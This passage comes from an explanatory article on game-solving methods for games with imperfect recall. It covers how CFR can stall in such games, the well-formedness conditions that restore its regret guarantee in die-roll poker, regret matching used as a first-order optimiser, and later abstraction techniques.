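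From then on player 1 earns 0. Continuing with C–D would lose money as long as the direction remains a coin toss, and choosing right more often would make no difference as long as player 1 always passes. Making both changes together would earn 1 after C and lose ξ after D, for an average of (1 − ξ)/4. With ξ = 0.2, player 1 forgoes 0.2 per round, however long CFR runs. Averaging doesn't cause this loss, because the strategy no longer changes.

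The strategies in the erased-direction game stop changing even sooner. At even odds, player 2 does better by abstaining than by playing on, so from the second iteration onwards she always abstains. Left and right remain tied for both players.

Both freezes depend on exact ties, and the random card sampling used by the 2009 programs would probably break them. The examples rule out a general guarantee for CFR, but they are weak evidence about how often it gets stuck in poker. The deadlock game also violates a condition that Lanctot and colleagues later use to restore the guarantee, because player 2 can tell apart situations that player 1 has merged by forgetting.

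### What CFR shares with the driver

The deadlock and the absent-minded driver problem appear to involve the same test, though Lanctot and colleagues do not make the comparison. At every information set, CFR compares the available actions and treats the rest of the strategy as fixed, as Aumann and colleagues recommended the driver do at an exit. It can therefore stop at a strategy that only a joint change would improve.

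For the driver, continuing with probability 2/3 is the only plan that passes the test, and it is also the best plan. In the deadlock game, a poor strategy passes too. No play of that game reaches an information set twice, so the test's weakness does not come from absent-mindedness.

The two tests also weight positions differently. The driver weights each exit by how often his own plan brings him there, while CFR ignores the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching a position. CFR therefore keeps comparing left with right even after player 1 stops reaching that choice, but the deadlock remains because the two directions still tie.

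The usual form of CFR cannot be applied to the driver. Its formula relies on each play of the game passing through any information set at most once, which Lanctot and colleagues state as a requirement. The driver must continue at the first exit to reach the second, and both exits belong to the same information set, so it is unclear what "doing everything possible to get there" would mean when he is also deciding whether to continue. Waugh and colleagues add a second requirement, that different actions at one information set must not lead to the same later one. Their poker programs meet both requirements because they remember all the betting.

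The dispute over what the driver's present choice implies about his other visits also doesn't affect the poker programs. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that exactly the same strategies pass the causal and evidential tests in one-player games without absent-mindedness. The only remaining difficulty is the ordinary one of improving several choices at once.

### Exact solutions are out of reach

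Forgetting also causes problems for other standard methods. A common way to solve zero-sum games is to write a strategy in sequence form, as a list of probabilities for sequences of the player's own moves. This turns the game into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The method works because, with perfect recall, an action at an information set identifies the player's whole sequence of earlier moves. Once the player forgets, the same action may follow several sequences, and Waugh and colleagues note that the sequence form is no longer well defined. Faster gradient-based methods that use the sequence form fail for the same reason.

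Another approach replaces the forgetful player with several players who share one payoff and each know different things. None of them forgets anything, but the game now has more than two players, and Waugh and colleagues had no efficient method for solving such games.

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that solving forgetful games exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all such games would also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known. They later gave an algorithm, but it takes exponential time, and its strategies can require exponential space to store.

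Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding the best strategy is NP-hard with only one player and no absent-mindedness, even when the game tree is three moves deep and the player has three actions at each information set. With perfect recall, the one-player problem can be solved in polynomial time.

### First-order optima

A more modest goal is to find a strategy that passes the one-choice test. The expected payoff of a behaviour strategy is a polynomial in its action probabilities, because the probability of reaching each end point is a product of them. For the driver, the polynomial is 4p − 3p².

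In the deadlock game, suppose player 2 keeps to the frozen strategy and player 1 passes with A–B, continues with probability x with C–D, and chooses right with probability q. Player 1 then earns

x(2q − 1 − ξ)/4.

CFR is stuck at x = 0 and q = 1/2, although the best choice is x = 1 and q = 1. From that point, increasing x alone lowers the payoff, and changing q alone has no effect. Continuing raises the payoff only when q is above (1 + ξ)/2.

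Tewolde and colleagues proved that, in one-player games, the strategies that pass the one-choice test with frequency beliefs are exactly the first-order optima of the payoff polynomial. At such an optimum, no small change in the strategy increases the payoff at a positive rate. The best strategy is always one of these optima, but others may be far worse.

A strategy that passes a first-order test need not be the best even among nearby strategies. In one example, an absent-minded player earns 5 by choosing left on the first visit to an information set and right on the second, followed by a suitable final move. A player who always chooses a third action earns 0, and changing one choice does not help. But shifting a small probability ε from the third action equally to left and right earns 5 × (ε/2)². A first-order test misses this gain because it is proportional to ε², so its rate of increase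 is zero at ε = 0.

### Regret matching without CFR

First-order optima are easier to compute than best strategies. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that most improves the payoff, can find an approximate first-order optimum in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested whether regret matching would find these optima faster in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026).

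One approach drops CFR's counterfactual values, which make little sense when a player can visit an information set more than once in a game, and applies regret matching to the slope of the payoff polynomial with respect to each action's probability. It also uses the latest strategy to avoid the problem with averaging.

If the absentminded driver continues with probability p, the slopes of his expected payoff are 4 − 2p for continuing and 4p for exiting. They are equal at p = 2/3, which is his best plan. Starting from a coin toss, regret matching gives p the values 0.5, 1, 0.25, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.67. It finds the best plan within a few iterations, although CFR in its usual form excludes his problem.

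The benchmark has 61 one-player problems, some with more than ten million positions. In some, an agent cannot tell whether it is in a test or in real use. In others, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates but must forget the unsuitable ones it has checked, as in Battleship if the player forgot every miss. The rest are random. Tewolde and colleagues ran each first-order method from 12 random starting strategies and counted it as converged when the remaining first-order gain was at most one millionth.

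| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, a commercial solver that seeks the true best strategy | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive form of gradient descent | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching⁺ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Regret matching⁺ is a variant that resets negative totals to zero after every iteration. In the earlier example, folding's total of −2 would become 0. The totals after two iterations would then be 2 and 5, so the player would call with probability 2/7 instead of 2/5.

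Tewolde and colleagues report that regret matching converged faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. The advantage looks smaller in the 21 problems they list in detail, where regret matching was at most about 16 times faster when both methods finished. On several large problems, however, gradient descent reached its time or iteration limit before converging. AMSGrad converged most often, but it used the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching has no such settings to tune.

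The theory covers less than the experiments. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) proved in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* that, with suitable starting totals, regret matching⁺ comes within ε of a first-order optimum after a number of iterations that grows at most as 1/ε⁴. With the usual starting totals of zero, their general upper bound on iterations grows as 1/ε⁸.

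They also proved that plain regret matching can take exponentially long, even when two players share the same payoff. A good action's total regret may be so negative that it takes many iterations to become positive again, and the strategy does not improve until then. The result also applies to forgetful players, because a single player who picks a row of a payoff table, forgets it and then picks a column faces the same problem.

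The speed advantage over gradient descent and the higher payoffs have only been observed, not proven. On the listed problems where Gurobi found the best strategy, the first-order methods also found it. But Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem in which both gradient descent and regret matching settle on a strategy arbitrarily worse than the best.

These results concern players who share a single payoff, whereas poker is zero-sum. In zero-sum games, the latest strategy from regret matching may never converge, even with perfect recall. Poker programs that rely on CFR therefore still need a bound on total regret and a way of averaging the strategies that preserves what they earn individually.

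## When the regret guarantee survives forgetting

Forgetting can break CFR's guarantee because gains and losses may cancel within a merged information set. They cannot cancel if the merged situations all favour the same actions in fixed proportion. Lanctot and colleagues gave conditions that ensure this and proved that CFR keeps its guarantee in any game that meets them.

### Poker with dice

Their main example is a small game called die-roll poker. Each player puts one chip in the pot and secretly rolls a six-sided die. After a round of betting, both secretly roll a second die and bet again. Each round allows at most two raises, worth two chips each in the first round and four in the second. If nobody folds, the player with the higher dice total wins the pot.

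In the forgetful version, players entering the second round forget their first roll and know only the total of their two dice and all the betting. Rolling a 1 and then a 5 therefore becomes the same situation as rolling a 4 and then a 2, and 36 pairs of rolls shrink to 11 totals. This reduces the regret entries that CFR must store by 67%, from 2,610 to 860.

The original proof does not apply when players forget their individual rolls, even though forgetting them seems harmless because only the totals matter at the showdown. A player may raise more often after a first roll of 4 than after a 1, so the player's own choices can make some of the merged situations more likely than others.

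### The four conditions

The analysis compares the forgetful game with a perfect-recall refinement, which splits the merged information sets until players forget nothing. Ordinary die-roll poker is one such refinement of the forgetful version. Every game has at least one, because the information sets can be split until the players see everything.

The forgetful game is well-formed if, for every pair of information sets I₁ and I₂ that it merges, the end points that can follow I₁ can be matched one to one with those that can follow I₂ in a way that meets four conditions. In the table, z is an end point after I₁ and z′ is its match after I₂.

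| What must match | In symbols | In die-roll poker |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, up to a constant factor k | uᵢ(z) = k × uᵢ(z′) | Payoffs depend only on the bets and totals, so k = 1 |
| Chance probabilities, up to a constant factor ℓ | π_c(z) = ℓ × π_c(z′) | All sequences of rolls are equally likely, so ℓ = 1 |
| The opponents' information sets and actions throughout the game | X₋ᵢ(z) = X₋ᵢ(z′) | The opponent never sees the player's rolls |
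| The player's own information sets and actions from the merged set onwards | Xᵢ(I₁, z) = Xᵢ(I₂, z′) | The player never recovers the first roll |

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, π_c is the probability of all the chance events leading to an end point, and X is the ordered list of information sets and actions in the forgetful game. In die-roll poker, each end point after "1, then 5" pairs with the one after "4, then 2" that has the same bets and the same rolls by the opponent.

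### Why the regrets cannot cancel

An action's counterfactual regret depends on how likely chance and the opponents are to allow each end point, how the player acts from the information set onwards, and the payoffs. Between I₁ and I₂, the first of these differs only by the factor ℓ, the second does not differ at all, and the third differs only by the factor k. Lanctot and colleagues therefore obtain, for every action a,

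R⁺(I₁, a) = kℓ × R⁺(I₂, a).

The regret at a merged information set is the sum of the regrets at the sets it combines. For example, five pairs of rolls total 6, so if raising has a regret of 10 at that total after a given betting sequence, each pair contributes exactly 2. Positive and negative regrets therefore cannot cancel, and when regret matching reduces the sum, it reduces every part. These parts are the local regrets of the perfect-recall refinement, so the usual proof applies and their sum bounds the total regret.

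The resulting Theorem 1 states that after T iterations

average regret in the refinement ≤ ΔK√n / √T.

As before, Δ is the gap between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, and n is the largest number of actions at any information set. K is the sum, over all the player's information sets in the forgetful game, of the largest value of kℓ at each one. In die-roll poker, K equals the number of those information sets.

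The bound holds in the full game as well as in the abstraction. A player in the full game can follow a forgetful strategy by ignoring some of what they remember. The theorem bounds that strategy's regret against the best strategy that uses every roll, so CFR can run entirely in the abstraction and still have low regret in the full game. Earlier counterexamples had shown that abstraction does not guarantee this in general.

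Theorem 1 concerns regret and does not by itself solve the averaging problem. In die-roll poker, however, a suitable average exists. It weights each iteration's second-round strategy by the player's probability of reaching the merged situation, summed over all the first rolls that could have led there. Neither the payoffs nor the opponent's behaviour depends on which of those rolls occurred, so the averaged strategy earns exactly the average of what the separate strategies earn.

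### When the match is only approximate

Suppose player 2 must pay player 1 a bonus at the showdown, equal to some fraction of the pot, whenever player 1's second roll is even. "1, then 5" and "4, then 2" now have slightly different payoffs. Lanctot and colleagues call a game skew well-formed if it meets the other three conditions and the paired payoffs differ, after scaling by k, by no more than some amount δ. Theorem 2 gives the bound

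average regret in the refinement ≤ ΔK√n / √T + Σ m(I) × δ(I).

The sum runs over the player's information sets in the forgetful game. For each set I, m(I) is the number of refinement sets it merges and δ(I) is the largest payoff mismatch among them, multiplied by ℓ. Only the first term shrinks with more iterations, so the theorem does not guarantee that regret approaches zero.

The second term can also be far too large to be informative. With a bonus of 5% of the pot, it exceeds 500 chips for player 1, although nobody can lose more than about 14 chips in a hand.

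The requirement on the player's own later information can be relaxed. In a three-round version of die-roll poker, for example, players might know only their total in round two but recover the separate rolls in round three. Lanctot and colleagues proved that the bound in Theorem 1 still holds for such games, because play continues in the same way from each of the merged situations. They saw no practical advantage in relaxing the requirement, though.

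The other two conditions are harder to give up. The deadlock game violates only the condition on opponents, yet CFR gets stuck in it. Lanctot and colleagues say a similar game can be built that violates only the condition on chance.

### What the experiments found

Lanctot and colleagues ran CFR in imperfect-recall versions of three games and measured the two players' combined average regret in the full game. Besides die-roll poker, they used phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied square must keep trying others until one is free, and the opponent does not learn how many attempts this took.

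The third game was Bluff, also known as liar's dice. Each player secretly rolls two dice, and the players take turns making ever higher bids about all four dice, such as "at least two fives", until one challenges the other's bid. The loser of the challenge gives up a die, and a player with no dice left loses the game.

| Game | What players forget | Well-formed | Memory saved | Regret in the full game |
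|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-roll poker | The first roll | Yes | 67% | Falls towards zero |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | The order of failed attempts within a turn | Yes | 20% | Falls towards zero |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | The order of successful moves | No | 87% | Levels off above zero |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | How failures and successes alternated | No | 90% | Levels off above zero |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | The order of all moves | No | 99.6% | Levels off above zero |
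| Bluff | All but the last eight bids | No | 85% | Slightly higher than with full memory |

Theorem 1 predicts the first two results. In both games, CFR used less memory but had the same regret as on the full game. In die-roll poker with the bonus, regret after a fixed number of iterations rose as the bonus increased from 5% to 20% and 80% of the pot. This is consistent with Theorem 2, though regret stayed far below the theorem's limit.

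The theorems do not cover the other four rows. A tic-tac-toe player who holds the centre and a corner but forgets which came first has merged two situations that the opponent may be able to tell apart. An opponent who tried the centre between those two moves would have found it occupied only if the player had taken it first.

The theorems also don't explain why forgetting the order of successful moves led to slightly lower regret than the other two versions the theory doesn't cover. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that remembering failed attempts in order helps because those attempts reveal the opponent's moves. But this version had 29% more entries than the next largest, which may account for some of the difference.

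In Bluff, regret rose steadily as players remembered fewer bids, but remembering eight was nearly as good as remembering them all. This gradual increase suggests that a bound might exist for games that only slightly violate the condition on opponents. Lanctot and colleagues left its form open.

### The Hold'em abstractions

Neither theorem covers the 2009 Texas hold'em abstractions. When two hands share a bucket on the river after the same betting, the player's own later information matches, because no cards remain to be dealt and the program records every bet, but the other conditions fail.

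If a player folds, the payoff depends only on the bets and is the same for both hands, so k must equal 1. Each opposing hand that one of them beats must then pair with an opposing hand that the other beats. The two hands must therefore win equally often, but the buckets group hands that are only similar in strength.

Theorem 2 would allow this mismatch in payoffs, but not the mismatch in which hands opponents may hold. Suppose one of the programs that distinguish all starting hands only until the flop later merges a pair of aces with a pair of kings, and no ace is among the shared cards. The opponent can hold a pair of aces in only one way if the player has two aces, but in six ways if the player has two kings. An opponent with aces knew their hand before the flop, so no one-to-one pairing can preserve their information.

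A program can play well without a guarantee, and the lack of one does not affect the evidence from matches and exploitability tests. But *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, 2018) still listed the 2009 approach among methods that guarantee nothing about the quality of their strategies.

### Bounds that do not depend on CFR

Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, relaxed the condition on chance as well. Their theorems still require a one-to-one pairing that preserves the opponents' information and actions throughout the game, and the player's own information and actions from the merged set onwards. Payoffs and chance probabilities may differ, and the bound depends on the size of each difference. Any equilibrium of the forgetful game is then an approximate equilibrium of the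 full game, whatever algorithm found it. A similar bound holds for any strategies with low regret at every information set, which matters in practice because no good method exists for finding equilibria of forgetful games.

Kroer and Sandholm's bound is also much tighter. It adds up errors only along a single line of the player's own choices and weights them by how likely they are to matter, whereas Theorem 2 adds up the worst mismatch at every information set in the game. They illustrate the difference with pairs of aces, kings and twos. In the worst case, aces differ from kings as much as from twos, because in each comparison at least one opposing hand changes the winner. Weighting by probability makes aces and kings much more similar.

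Finding the abstraction with the smallest bound is NP-complete, even with one player and a game tree two levels high. For a single level of a suitable game, however, the task is to cluster similar information sets. Kroer and Sandholm did this for the 36 pairs of rolls in die-roll poker. With one or two groups, the bound exceeded the largest payoff in the game. With eight groups, it was below the cost of always folding, and with 11, the number of possible totals, it was zero.

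Kroer and Sandholm also tested CFR on a version with four-sided dice in which the two players' rolls were correlated, so the merged situations differed in their chance probabilities. Even with the strongest correlation, the players' combined regret fell to about 0.25, compared with 1 for always folding. In all but the least correlated games, regret stopped falling after about 1,000 iterations, probably because the abstraction had discarded useful information. They did not calculate a bound for any hold'em abstraction.

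### Giving memory back where it is needed

Čermák and colleagues repair an abstraction during solving instead of restricting how it may forget. Their method can start from any forgetful abstraction of any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall. It runs CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, in the abstraction while tracking regret separately at a small random sample of the full game's information sets. If regret at one of these sets falls more slowly than CFR's guarantee for the full game allows, the method removes that set from its merged group.

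A second rule speeds this up by splitting a group when its members favour different actions in the current iteration. This rule is not enough by itself, as an example with two merged information sets, here called A and B, shows:

| | Left in A | Right in A | Left in B | Right in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd iterations | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even iterations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Both sets favour left in odd iterations and right in even ones, so the rule never separates them. But on average, left is better in A and right is better in B. Their regrets cancel, so the player chooses each action half the time and averages 2.75 instead of 5.

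With both rules, the method's average regret in the full game after T iterations is at most a constant divided by the cube root of T, with any chosen probability below 1. This guarantee is of little practical use because it applies only after more than 2ᴺ iterations, where N is the number of information sets in the full game.

The method did far better than this in experiments. Čermák and colleagues started from a crude abstraction that merged information sets with the same number of earlier moves by the player and the same number of available actions. In three games with roughly 100,000 information sets each, the method reached a combined exploitability of 0.05 with abstractions that had between 0.9% (in a small poker game) and 2.4% as many information sets as the full game. Čermák and colleagues expect existing hold'em abstractions to make good starting points, but they have not tried this.

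### Remembering during training

In *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding*, Heymann and Lanctot (2025) let the player remember during training but penalize it for using the extra information. The penalty depends on how far the player's strategy departs from its own average over the situations that the player should not be able to tell apart. The algorithm outputs this average, which is always a legal strategy for the forgetful player.

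If the extra information restores perfect recall, the total regret is again at most the sum of the positive local regrets. But the theorem limits regret only in the training game, with its penalties and extra information, not in the original game.

One of their tests resembles the deadlock game. Alice sees a random signal, "same" or "different", and chooses heads or tails. Bob sees her choice but not the signal, and he can choose heads or tails, or pass. They share one payoff, so they count as a single player who forgets the signal. Early in training, Bob does best by passing, which stops the pair from learning to use Alice's choice as a code for the signal. In 1,000 runs, a version of CFR never reached a payoff above 0.95, while progressive hiding did so 48% of the time. Heymann and Lanctot tested only games with shared payoffs and left competitive games such as poker for later work.

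They also replace the game tree with a representation called product form. In this form, a play of the game is a list of the chance outcome and every move, and a separate map specifies what the player knows at each decision. Changing what a player remembers then changes only the map, whereas with a game tree, the same change could require a new tree.

### Converting forgetful games into easier ones

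Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) convert forgetful games into a class called A-loss recall, in which players may forget which action they chose earlier, but not that they made a choice there, and never forget what chance has revealed. One-player games in this class can be solved in polynomial time. With two players, finding the best payoff that one of them can guarantee also takes polynomial time if that player has perfect recall and the opponent has A-loss recall, but it is NP-hard if the roles are reversed.

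Changing the order of moves is sometimes enough to give a game A-loss recall. Suppose a die is rolled, Alice learns something about the result and picks a side of her coin, and then Bob picks a side of his without knowing anything. If they form one team, the team forgets what Alice learned. But Bob could choose first, and then the team would forget only his choice, so the game would have A-loss recall. Gimbert and colleagues show that a polynomial-time test can identify the one-player games that such reordering makes easy.

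They also prove that any game without absent-mindedness can be converted into an equivalent one with A-loss recall, although the new game may be exponentially larger. Poker abstractions don't have A-loss recall, because their players remember every bet but forget cards. Converting them could therefore use up the memory that forgetting cards was meant to save.
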